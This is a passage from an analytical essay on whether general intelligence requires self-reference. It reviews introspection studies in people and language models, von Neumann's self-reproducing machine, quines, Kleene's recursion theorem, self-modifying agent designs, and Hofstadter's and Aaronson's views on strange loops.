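In the last row of the table, Yin and colleagues ask whether a brain can recognise itself as a brain. In one sense it clearly can, because people know that they think with their brains. But they learned this from anatomy and medicine, not by looking inward. Aristotle believed that the brain cooled the blood, and nobody takes this as a sign that he lacked general intelligence. An agent can likewise learn from its source code that it contains a call to a language model.

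It is harder to say whether people or models have any special access to their own workings. Philosophers call it privileged access when someone can know their own mental state in a way that others cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person can notice without observing their own behaviour. Such access would be useful to a self-modifying system, which could detect internal faults directly instead of inferring them from its mistakes.

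People appear to have poor access to the causes of their own behaviour. In the much-cited review *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) proposed that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes, meaning those that lead from a stimulus to a response. In the studies they reviewed, participants were sometimes unaware of a stimulus that had influenced them, unaware that their response had changed, or unaware that the stimulus had caused the change.

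Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's explanations of their own behaviour were similar to the explanations observers gave. The participants may therefore have been guessing at their reasons, as the observers were.

Critics attacked both the evidence and this inference. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) judged the review selective and argued that participants might have responded to what they thought the experimenters wanted. It also objected to the comparison with observers, because participants and observers might agree when both are right as well as when both are guessing. Other critics reanalysed one of the supporting studies and found clear evidence that its participants did have access to their mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access, instead of whether they have it at all.

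Later experiments avoided part of this difficulty by asking people to explain choices they had not made. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the best-known one, in which participants chose the face they found more attractive from pairs of photographs. According to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*, a separate group had rated the women in the two photographs equally attractive. On some trials, the researchers secretly gave participants the photograph they had rejected. Participants often failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness.

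Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were too polite to mention it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which describes later work, likewise reports that the effect persists when researchers take attention, engagement and social pressure into account.

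The effect does not depend on similar-looking faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Lars Hall and colleagues (2010) asked people to choose between two jams or two teas, then sample their choice again and explain it. Before the second sample, the researchers secretly switched the jams or teas. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the alternatives were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

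In these experiments, people who fail to notice a switched jam may have forgotten how the first one tasted, rather than lacked insight into their reasons. Their explanations are stronger evidence, because someone who praises a jam they rejected a minute ago cannot be reporting what led them to choose it. People therefore make up at least some of the reasons they sincerely offer, and cannot tell that they have done so. Since the participants were ordinary, generally intelligent adults, general intelligence evidently does not require reliable knowledge of the reasons for one's own actions.

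### Can language models introspect?

Language models also invent reasons. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice examples whose correct answer always came first. The models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option on new questions. When asked to explain their answers, they generally argued for the option they had chosen and did not mention its position. Their explanations closely resemble those in Nisbett and Wilson's cases of people who did not know that a stimulus had affected them.

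A model might still have some privileged access to its own states, just as a person who misjudges their motives can still tell when they are hungry. The main test is to compare the model with an outsider that has the same information, just as Nisbett and Wilson compared their subjects with observers.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about their own hypothetical behaviour. For example, a model might complete the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". If asked in a separate conversation what the second character of its answer would be, it should reply "u". The models had to answer at once, without reasoning in writing.

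Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of task. Llama 70B, from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did, with 49.4% accuracy against 36.6%. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples.

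In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it how it now behaved. On questions where its answers had changed, it predicted its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests that it was not just recalling facts about itself from its earlier training. Binder and colleagues think that models may briefly simulate their own answer and then report the property they were asked about.

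If so, the ability is narrow. Models could not predict properties of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Yet an agent trying to improve would gain more from knowing that it gives in too easily than from knowing the second letter of its next answer.

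Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no privileged access. They tested 21 open models, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, on grammar and word prediction. Language models allow an unusually direct test of introspection because researchers can read off the probability that a model assigns to a sentence and then ask the model which of two sentences is better. If a model can introspect, its stated judgments should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

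A model's judgments may match its own probabilities better than those of other models even if it has no special access to them, simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. Song and colleagues therefore included near-twins, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting values, and adjusted for similarity statistically. On 294 pairs of sentences where the models disagreed enough to be informative, no model predicted itself better than similarity would explain. The correlation between a model's judgments and its own probabilities was also weak, at no more than 0.25. Four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions gave the same result.

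Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues' result might also reflect differences between models, since Llama and GPT-4o are not nearly identical. But the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Binder and colleagues found self-prediction only after training, and Song and colleagues tested models without that training. Both results would hold if models can learn to predict themselves but do not do so spontaneously. To settle the matter, someone would have to train two nearly identical models to predict one of them and compare their accuracy.

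A similar dispute arose over temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One group reported that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) then tested whether models judge their own temperature better than they judge other models'. They did not, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Any reader can infer a high temperature from a wildly worded sentence, so the model that wrote it can do the same without inside knowledge.

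### Thoughts placed in a model

Researchers can get around the problem of outside clues by changing something inside the model that the text does not reveal. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic does this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. As a model processes text, it computes internal values called activations. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might inject thoughts this way, and he asked whether it detected one.

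Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named a related idea, such as loudness or shouting. It did so before the injected concept had appeared in its response, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own text. In a test with 50 words, it succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported a thought. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not make the model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question.

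In the other 80% of trials, the model failed. After one injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injection. He describes the ability as highly unreliable and says its mechanism may be shallow.

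*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the central finding in an open model, Qwen-32B. But other researchers doubt that the models are noticing the injected thought itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments by Lederman and Mahowald in which open models could detect that something was abnormal but often made up an answer about which concept had been injected.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) designed a test to separate the two possibilities. As in Lindsey's experiment, some trials had an injection and some had none. In a third kind of trial, the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. A model that could monitor its activations should be able to tell this apart from an injection, whereas a model that only detects an anomaly should confuse the two.

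Two of the open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, at first reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false alarms. But they also reported injections when the researchers had only altered the prompt. When asked to choose between "altered prompt", "injection" and "neither", Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "neither". Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude model Lindsey used because it was not available outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could both copy out a sentence and name a concept he had injected as they read it. They may therefore distinguish text from injected thoughts better than the open models do.

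Singh and colleagues add that even a perfect score would not prove introspection in the strong sense. A simple alarm that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal value exceeded a threshold would pass the test without understanding its own state. To tell such an alarm from real self-monitoring, researchers need to look at the mechanism inside the model, as *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also argues. In early work of this kind, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the position of an injection while keeping the visible text the same, and found support for a causal link between the internal change and the model's report.

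The evidence so far suggests that models have some access to their internal states, but that this access is patchy, depends on training and prompting, and may amount to little more than detecting that something is abnormal. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call it "quasi-introspection". In this respect, models are much like people, who also explain themselves fluently and often wrongly. The last row of the analogy therefore holds up better than the row on self-improvement. But this similarity counts against the argument, because it is a shared weakness that has not stopped people from being generally intelligent.

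### What one example can prove

Even a perfect analogy with humans would not show that general intelligence requires self-reference, because a single example can show that something is possible but not that there is no other way to do it. Hall gives the example of self-reproduction. When he wrote, engineers had never built a manufacturing system that could reproduce itself, but living cells showed that such a system could exist. In the same way, people prove that a physical system can be generally intelligent. If people were also fully self-referential, they would prove that the two properties can go together, but a designer might still find a way to build a generally intelligent system without full self-reference.

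Yudkowsky warned against treating features of people as requirements for AI. Evolution, he writes, is "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". It builds on whatever is already there, so the human mind may have a feature because an ancestor had it and not because intelligence needs it. His example of the danger is the argument that intelligence requires senses such as vision, because early attempts to build general intelligence without them failed. Those early systems could not walk on two legs either, and nobody infers that intelligence requires legs. Yudkowsky does think that senses matter, but he bases this on a specific theory of what they contribute to thinking.

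He also warned against the opposite mistake of discarding a human feature because it looks irrelevant, when it may be important. There is some evidence, for instance, that the brain machinery for face recognition, which seems like a peculiarity of a social species, also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. By this reasoning, it would be rash to dismiss self-reference just because the analogy doesn't prove that it is necessary.

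To make their case, Yin and colleagues would need to explain what self-reference contributes to general intelligence and why nothing else could contribute it, as Yudkowsky tried to do for the senses. They don't attempt this in their table. They do identify a contribution in their other argument, that humans may design a fixed part of an agent badly, but this shows only that a fixed part might hold an agent back.

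Yudkowsky expected an AI that understood its own design to be able to improve itself in ways that people cannot, but he thought this ability would come late. In the early stages, human programmers would make nearly all the improvements, and the AI would contribute much only once it was already fairly intelligent. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was a consequence of building such a system and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Yin and colleagues present self-reference as something that agents should have because people have it, whereas Yudkowsky thought that people lack its full form and that a machine could put it to good use only after becoming intelligent by other means.

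## Is self-reference logically required for a system that can improve every part of itself?

An argument from logic might show that self-reference is necessary, though the analogy with people cannot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues offer such an argument in their paper on hyperagents. Suppose a meta agent improves a task agent by rewording its prompts. However long it runs, it will never give the task agent a calculator, because its designers did not write it to add tools. They could build a second meta agent to rewrite the first, but then the second one's design would set the limit. A third would only move the limit up a level, and so on without end. The series stops only if some improver can also edit itself, which is why Zhang, Zhao and colleagues require self-reference.

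Their example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The designers wrote one step by hand, which reads the agent's code and past test results and produces an instruction for what to improve next. The agent cannot edit this step, however good it gets at programming. A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining the task agent and the meta agent in one program and letting the meta agent edit all of it.

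Even so, a hyperagent does not edit everything. In the main experiments, the language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which earlier versions to build on all stayed fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues accept that a fully self-referential algorithm should be able to modify the tests and the selection rule too, but they report only preliminary attempts at modifying the selection rule. By their own argument, the system still has a limit, although it is now a level higher.

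### Would a fixed improver be good enough?

The meta agent that only rewords prompts is limited because it could never write some programs. A fixed meta agent that writes Python code doesn't have this limit, since Python can express any computation. Even a simple improver that listed every possible text in order of length would eventually write the best task agent. This would take far too long to be practical, because an alphabet of 100 characters allows 10^200 texts that are only 100 characters long.

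For an improver that writes general-purpose code, then, the regress argument is about how quickly it finds improvements. A fixed improver built on a capable language model might quickly find most worthwhile changes but, in practice, never find others. We can't tell by logic alone how many it would miss, or whether general intelligence depends on them.

A self-editing system also depends on its initial design, because the first version determines the first edit, the resulting version determines the next, and so on. The only other influence is outside input. If the first version is too poor an improver to ever write a better one, its ability to edit itself will not help it improve.

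Two agents that can rewrite each other would also end the regress. Every part of both is open to improvement, although neither edits itself. If the pair counts as one system, however, that system is self-referential, so whether this is a real exception depends on where one draws the boundary.

### How a program can describe itself

To edit itself sensibly, a program needs some description of itself, and this could lead to another endless series. In *Bio-Reflective Architectures for Evolutionary Innovation*, Hickinbotham and Stepney (2016) explain the problem for software that monitors itself while running. The monitor is also a running program, so complete self-monitoring would need a second monitor to watch the first, a third to watch the second, and so on, and only the program at the bottom would do any useful work. In practice, programmers let each level represent only part of the system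 and stop adding levels when more no longer seem worthwhile.

A quine shows that a complete self-description need not lead to such a series. This one, in Python, is 41 characters long:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program stores the text between the quotation marks as a template named "c". In the template, "%r" marks a gap for quoted text, and "%%" produces a single percent sign. The final instruction fills the gap with a copy of the template and prints the result, which is exactly the line above.

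The template describes everything in the program except the template itself. The program fills that gap by using the template twice, once as the pattern to print and once as the text inserted into the pattern. The program cannot contain a full copy of itself, because any part of a text is shorter than the whole.

Programmers consider it cheating if a quine opens its own file and prints the contents, because the program then gets its text from the operating system instead of generating it from what it contains.

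### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann used the same trick to design a machine that could reproduce. He described it in lectures in 1949. After von Neumann's death, Arthur Burks edited the lectures into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

Von Neumann began by observing that living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complex, whereas a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it as well as rules for following the plan, so a machine that built a copy of itself would have to contain its own plan. In a later version of the theory, machines occupy squares on a grid, and von Neumann calculated that the plan of a machine filling a rectangle of n squares would take up at least 2n + 12 squares. The plan of a 1,000-square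 machine would need at least 2,012 squares, so it could not fit inside the machine.

He solved this by attaching the plan to the outside of the machine. The complete system has four parts:

- The constructor, A, reads a plan and builds whatever it describes out of loose parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates a plan without following it.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order.
- The blueprint, φ(A+B+C), describes the three machines but not itself.

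The controller first has the copier turn the blueprint into two copies. The constructor then uses up one copy to build a new A+B+C, and the controller attaches the other to the new machine and releases it. If the copier makes three copies, the parent keeps one as well. The constructor follows the blueprint as instructions and the copier duplicates it, much as a quine uses its template twice. Von Neumann wrote that this was "not a vicious circle", because he had defined A, B and C to work with any blueprint before he gave them their own.

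The blueprint can also describe another machine, D, which the system then builds along with its offspring. If a random error changes the description of D, later generations inherit the change, but an error in the description of A, B or C makes the next generation sterile. A line of machines can therefore keep changing while its machinery for building and copying stays the same. Von Neumann thought copying was the essential step, because a device of fixed size could copy a plan of any size. The regress argument leaves out the possibility that a fixed part need not limit the complexity of what it handles.

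Living things sometimes alter their own copying machinery. Hickinbotham and Stepney mention the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to DNA damage by producing enzymes that copy damaged DNA better but make more errors. This raises the mutation rate while the population is under stress. A changeable copier can evidently be useful, though von Neumann's design allows inheritable change without one.

Von Neumann claimed only to have shown that self-reproduction was possible, and said he could not prove that his construction was optimal or his assumptions minimal. But he thought it very likely that a machine could not copy another directly, without a stored description, because the copier would have to probe the active machine and might change it. He also expected direct copying to lead to logical paradoxes.

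Later theorists found designs that avoid the stored description. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes models by Richard Laing in which a machine reproduces by inspecting its own structure. In one variant, the machine acts on each piece of information as it acquires it, so it doesn't need to store a description even temporarily. A stored description may still have advantages. Many simulated organisms copy themselves by self-inspection, and Hickinbotham and Stepney observe that these organisms seem to stop gaining complexity at some point, although no theoretical limit explains why.

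### Kleene's theorem

Quines and von Neumann's machine are both instances of a general result, the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It concerns any mechanical procedure, f, that takes the text of a program and always finishes by returning the text of a program. For every such procedure, there is a program e such that:

behaviour(e) = behaviour(f(e))

Two programs have the same behaviour if, for every input, they give the same output or both fail to give one.

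The choice of f connects the theorem to self-reference. Let f(x) be a program that prints the text x. The theorem implies that some program e behaves like the program that prints e, so e prints its own text and is therefore a quine. If f(x) is instead a program that counts the letters in x, the theorem yields a program that counts its own letters. In general, a programmer can write any program as though it had access to its own text, and the theorem guarantees that a program with that behaviour exists.

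To prove this, for any program u, let d(u) be a program that runs u on u's own text, then runs the output as a program on the input d(u) received. Let v be a program that takes u and outputs f(d(u)). The required program is e = d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own text, which gives f(d(v)), which is f(e). It then runs f(e) on its input, so e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

The theorem holds in every general-purpose programming language. It shows that self-reference is always possible and takes little to achieve, but not whether a program needs it or becomes more intelligent by having it.

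### A program that simulates, scores and rewrites itself

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang use Kleene's theorem to design a program that improves itself. They combine three procedures:

- sim(x) simulates program x for at most T steps and records what happens.
- V evaluates the record.
- M uses the evaluation to write a modified version of x.

Together they form the procedure g(x) = M(V(sim(x))), which takes a program and returns a modified version of it. Kleene's theorem guarantees that some program, ω, can apply g to its own text. ω simulates itself, scores the result and outputs a successor, which then runs and does the same. The simulation needs the time limit T because it might otherwise never finish, and the theorem covers only procedures that always finish.

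The paper's statement of this result contains a slip. It says, in effect, that behaviour(ω) = behaviour(g(ω)). Taken literally, this means that ω behaves exactly like its modified version, so the modification has made no difference. The argument requires a program ω that outputs g(ω). This is easily fixed by applying Kleene's theorem to a procedure that turns any text x into a program that outputs g(x). The formal definition in the paper's appendix already describes the right program.

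In that definition, the program has a body, H, and a description of the whole body, φ(H). The body contains the simulator, the controller, the settings that specify which V and M to use, and any other code. This is von Neumann's arrangement in software. V and M can implement almost any search method, including evolution and reinforcement learning. If they search for and check proofs, the program becomes equivalent to a Gödel machine.

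According to the paper's Theorem A1, such a program can reach every possible source code through a finite series of self-modifications. Every program in the series before the last can still simulate and rewrite itself. The program can change any part of its body, including the part that does the rewriting. To replace that part safely, it stores the new version as inactive data, then changes a setting so that the next program starts from the new version, and only then overwrites the old one. The Gödel Agent's recursive main function deals with a similar problem.

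In the paper's proof of the theorem, M goes through all possible texts in order of length, storing each one as data until it reaches the target text. M then outputs the target as the next program. V accepts every change along the way. According to the paper, a single step is also enough if M outputs the target text directly.

This proof uses an M chosen to suit the target. But under the paper's definitions, a program's stored V and M determine its next step. If M returns every text unchanged, the program will never change, so the theorem as stated is false for that program. The proof does show that, given a suitable M, the architecture lets a program change any part of itself, but not that a particular program will make useful changes. The program in the proof goes through texts in order and accepts all of them, so it can modify itself freely without being intelligent.

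### What complete self-modification requires

Theorem A2 is the closest thing to a proof that self-reference is necessary. It concerns "complete directed self-modification", which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang define as the ability to write any content in any region of one's own source code while leaving the other regions unchanged. The system must also keep this ability after each edit. This last condition presumably covers only edits that leave the program working, since a system that replaced its whole program with blanks could make no further edits.

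The theorem has two hypotheses:

- Self-containment: nothing outside the system supplies it with its own source code.
- Directedness: the system computes each edit itself, from its own code and from inputs such as rewards. This excludes random mutations and edits by someone else.

The theorem implies that a finite system that meets both hypotheses and has complete directed self-modification must contain a body, a stored description from which the system can regenerate the whole body, and an interpreter that reads the description.

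Two lemmas lead to this conclusion. Lemma A5 concerns an edit that changes nothing. The successor is identical to the original, so the system must output its entire source code to produce it. A system that can make every edit can therefore produce a complete description of itself. By Lemma A6, a finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself, for the reason already seen with quines. The system must therefore store its description in some other form and have machinery to expand it. Self-containment requires both the description and the machinery to be inside the system.

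Lemma A5 assumes that a system modifies itself by writing out a complete new program, but many programs edit themselves in place. A program that can overwrite any location in its own memory can change line 500 without reproducing the other lines, and it can leave itself unchanged by doing nothing. It could write any content anywhere in its memory without being able to output its full source code. The paper discusses in-place editing elsewhere, but its proof of the lemma does not cover it.

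By definition, a system that can write anything in any region of its code can rewrite the part that does the writing. Likewise, if a system can itself improve all its parts, and the improver is one of them, it can improve its improver. Self-reference in the sense of self-modification is therefore required, but trivially so. The theorem adds the less obvious claim that the system needs a stored self-description. That claim depends on the two hypotheses and on how edits work.

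### Agents that get their code from outside

Current self-modifying agents don't appear to satisfy the self-containment hypothesis. According to Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, a hyperagent's meta agent is given the location of its code files and has tools for opening and changing them. The Gödel Agent seems similar, because it inspects and replaces functions that its Python environment keeps in memory. Neither agent has to generate its code from an internal blueprint. Both can read their stored code, which programmers consider cheating in a quine but which works well for these agents.

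Zhang, Yuan and Zhang acknowledge this exception. They write that "no reflective structure is needed" if the environment gives a system its own code, but the system's self-modification is then not autonomous because it depends on external support.

That seems too strict, since every program depends on something outside it. A quine needs Python to run it, and von Neumann's machine needs a supply of loose parts. Hickinbotham and Stepney point out that an organism's genes don't describe the physics that turns them into a body. In their view, this incompleteness helps biological systems avoid the endless tower of monitors. Relying on a computer to read a file seems no more a loss of autonomy than relying on it to add two numbers. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang themselves treat the boundary between a system and its supporting environment as a design choice. Moving functions into the environment makes the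 self-referential core simpler but less adaptable.

The choice matters most for the language model. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang count the model as part of the agent, and they see its size as an obstacle because the weights far exceed what fits in a model's context window. But von Neumann's copier could duplicate a blueprint of any size without understanding it, and an agent with access to its own weight files could likewise copy them with one command. It could also overwrite any number in them. It would then have nearly everything the theorem's definition of complete self-modification requires, but it would not know which changes were good ones. For that, it would need to understand how its weights produce its behaviour, and neither theorem covers how a system could acquire that understanding.

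### Does any of this apply to general intelligence?

Both theorems are about which edits a program can make and what it must contain to make them. Neither involves general intelligence. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang don't argue that general intelligence requires complete self-modification, and their theorems don't imply it.

Computability theory gives a reason to doubt that self-reference is logically required, at least if general intelligence is a matter of what a system can do. For any program that rewrites itself, there is an interpreter that produces the same outputs from the same inputs without ever changing its own code. It stores the self-modifying program as data and simulates it step by step, so it can solve the same problems, although it may take longer. The interpreter does contain a self-referential program, as a defender of self-reference could point out, but the interpreter's own code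 never changes, so no ability strictly requires a system to be able to rewrite all its code.

This argument does not settle whether self-modification is the most practical way to become intelligent. An interpreter that simulates a brilliant self-modifying program is useless to designers who do not know how to write that program.

### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang also make the broader conjecture that there is a critical level of self-modelling for AI systems, which they call the introspection threshold. They suggest that below it, attempts at self-improvement accumulate errors and level off or decline, while at or above it, each round can produce a real gain. In the formal version, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with an architecture that simulates, evaluates and rewrites itself.

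The idea comes from von Neumann, who believed that machines below some minimum complexity could build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it could build machines at least as complex as themselves. He admitted that he had no proper definition of complexity.

Theorem A2 does not prove the conjecture. It concerns systems that can make every possible edit to themselves, whereas the conjecture concerns systems that can keep modifying themselves. A system with a fixed learning procedure might also do that. The conjecture also requires more than the theorem's lemmas show, which is that a system needs a self-description and an interpreter to expand it. Even a quine has these in a simple form. The lemmas don't show that the system must simulate its own operation or evaluate the results, which is what the paper means by introspection. The paper treats the two architectures as the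 same.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang call the question of whether their results apply to current language models "conditional and empirically unresolved". They judge from the models' architecture that these models have not crossed the threshold, and say that this does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They also note that crossing the threshold would not guarantee steadily improving performance, which would still depend on the evaluator and on how the system chose its modifications. No evaluator can correctly decide for every possible rewrite whether it is an improvement.

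They cite as evidence for the threshold that self-improving systems tend to level off after a few rounds. But they also describe a separate cause. Models can deteriorate when they train on AI-generated text, and this would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. They have no single measure of a language model's complexity and leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

Von Neumann guessed that his threshold was in the millions of parts, but said that the number depended on how one defined a part. A Python quine can reproduce its text with 41 characters because the interpreter parses and runs the code. An introspection threshold, if there is one, would presumably also depend on how much the agent's surroundings do for it.

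## Has general ability appeared without built-in self-reference?

Neither logic nor the human example shows that a general agent has to rewrite itself, so the remaining test is what engineers have built. Aaronson believes the AI systems of 2026 show that general intelligence doesn't need the strange loops Hofstadter described in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Hofstadter's own version of the idea is harder to refute, so it matters what he meant by them.

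### Hofstadter's strange loop

In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter defines a strange loop as a "paradoxical level-crossing feedback loop", in which moving up through a series of levels, each apparently above the last, leads back to the start. His usual example is M. C. Escher's print *Drawing Hands*, in which two hands draw each other. An artist should be on a higher level than the drawing, but each hand is both artist and drawing. A camera pointed at its own screen also produces a loop, but Hofstadter doesn't count it as strange because there is no real hierarchy to violate.

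Escher's loop exists only as a picture, so Hofstadter turns to Gödel for a real one. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed the logical system of *Principia Mathematica* so that no statement in it could refer to itself. Gödel gave every formula a code number, so that a statement about numbers could also be read as a statement about formulas. He then constructed a statement that amounts to "this statement has no proof in the system". Russell and Whitehead's design failed to prevent this because any system that can express enough arithmetic can also describe its own formulas.

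Hofstadter thinks that a self arises in a similar way. The activity of neurons forms patterns, which he calls symbols, that stand for things such as dogs or grocery stores. Some symbols represent the brain's own activity, and in doing so become part of the activity they represent. The most elaborate of them is "I". It seems to move the body, although at the lowest level there are only particles obeying physical laws. He calls the "I" an illusion, but one that people cannot live without.

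This is mainly a theory of consciousness. Hofstadter writes that his main goal in the 1979 book was to relate the self and consciousness to Gödel's discovery, and he complains that few readers noticed. Stephen Cass, reviewing the later book for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, also reads it as arguing that people owe their self-awareness to strange loops. As a teenager, Hofstadter had hoped that logic would explain thinking and creativity too. He lost nearly all of that faith over the next couple of decades, but kept his hunch about the self.

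Language models did, however, contradict his expectations about intelligence. In a 2023 interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said he was completely surprised that these models are feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through the network in one direction only. He would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network. But a signal that circles back through neurons is a physical circuit, and he defines a strange loop as abstract, not as a physical circuit. His surprise was therefore about how thinking is produced, and his account of the self could still hold.

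Hofstadter also does not accept chatbots' talk about themselves as confirmation. In *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, Gary Marcus reproduces Hofstadter's reply to someone who had apparently found support for the book in conversations with language models. Hofstadter wrote that recursion is relevant to consciousness in a certain sense, but not in the way such messages use the word.

### Aaronson's argument

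Aaronson grants that Hofstadter could be right about consciousness, but disputes the belief that one would need explicit self-reference to get "convincing and world-changing conversational intelligence". Other readers had formed a similar belief. John Clark (2026), in *Douglas Hofstadter, LLMs and self-referentiality*, names the 1979 book as one of the two that most shaped his outlook, but now thinks recent AI has shown many of its ideas to be wrong.

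The argument starts from the observation that today's AI systems outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, though nobody had to design any part of them to refer to itself. Aaronson explains this by noting that the most famous uses of self-reference in mathematics and computer science are proofs that something is impossible. For example, no program can always tell whether any other program will eventually stop. If one could, someone could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. Someone who only wants to build a computer doesn't need to think about self-reference, because a machine that can run any program can already run programs on their own code.

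Aaronson thinks a different old idea about intelligence has turned out to be right: intelligence consists of prediction, and prediction is a form of compression. A model that predicts the next word well can store a text in less space, because it only has to record where its predictions went wrong. The theoretical limit is the length of the shortest program that prints the text, known as the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Training a better model amounts to finding a tighter upper bound on that length.

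Self-reference appears only in the proof that no program can compute the limit exactly. If one could, a short program could search for the first text whose shortest description exceeds a million characters, and print it. That program would itself describe the text in far fewer than a million characters, which is a contradiction. Hofstadter traces this reasoning to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian who in 1904 considered the smallest whole number that takes at least thirty syllables to describe, a description that itself has fewer than thirty syllables.

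Aaronson discounts two features of current systems that look like built-in self-reference. Developers usually give a model instructions about its role and identity, but he says it doesn't need them to behave intelligently. A model also reads its own output, because it writes text one small piece at a time and takes in everything so far before adding the next piece. Aaronson calls this mere dynamical feedback.

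By an older definition, such feedback would be nearly enough. Faudemay (2016), in *AGI and reflexivity*, calls a process reflexive if it depends on its own earlier states as well as on its perceptions, actions and emotions. In simplified form:

S(t) = H(W(t−1), P, E, A, S(t−1))

S stands for the states of the neurons in a network, W for its weights, A for the thresholds at which neurons become active, P for perceptions and E for emotions, by which he means variables that influence memory and decisions. He conjectures that a neural network can be reflexive only if its top layer feeds back into its bottom layer. A separate equation lets the weights change over time, but he notes that this doesn't seem to be a direct condition of reflexivity.

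Faudemay also defines deliberation, in which a reflexive system produces sentences that then influence its later thinking. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers does something very similar. So if "self-reference" means reflexivity, current systems arguably have it, and Aaronson has removed the exception by definition. But reflexivity is very different from the self-reference that Yin and colleagues call indispensable. Apart from the perceptions and emotions, a counter that adds one to its previous total meets the definition of reflexivity, even though it never rewrites its rule for adding.

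### What the systems changed while they worked

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad illustrates Aaronson's premise about ability, though the premise doesn't depend on any single test. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's researchers said their model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access.

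A model that solves hard mathematical problems without tools cannot open or edit the code around it, and its weights normally don't change while it answers. It can write out ideas and reconsider them, but that only adds text for it to read. Solving such problems therefore doesn't seem to require self-modification during the work.

However, the Olympiad is a narrow test, and a system could win a gold medal without being general. Aaronson bases his case for generality on the range of subjects current models can handle.

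Aaronson's premise also covers only tasks "well-defined enough to judge", such as Olympiad problems. Running a research programme for ten years may not qualify, and neither does the open-ended growth of one's own abilities that the stricter sense of general intelligence requires.

### A loop that nobody designed

A follower of Hofstadter can accept all this and deny that it counts against strange loops, because Hofstadter never claimed that anyone would have to engineer one. In a dialogue in *I Am a Strange Loop*, the character who voices his views calls strange loops an "inevitable by-product" of brains that have symbols and guide bodies through a dangerous world. By this reasoning, a machine with rich enough concepts would develop a strange loop whatever its builders intended, so the lack of one in its design would not show that the machine lacks one.

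This is a good defence of Hofstadter, but it does little to support Yin and colleagues. A by-product of having symbols can't also be what makes the symbols possible. To support their case, the loop would have to contribute to general ability. In principle, researchers could test this by finding whatever mechanism a model uses to represent itself, disabling it, and measuring how well the model then does at physics or unfamiliar games. The loop would matter to intelligence if the scores collapsed, but would be incidental if the model lost only its ability to discuss itself. The experiments with injected thoughts suggest that some such mechanism may exist, but they don't test whether other abilities depend on it. Even if the loop proved vital, it would be self-representation, which doesn't require a system to change its own code.

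### Models that train models

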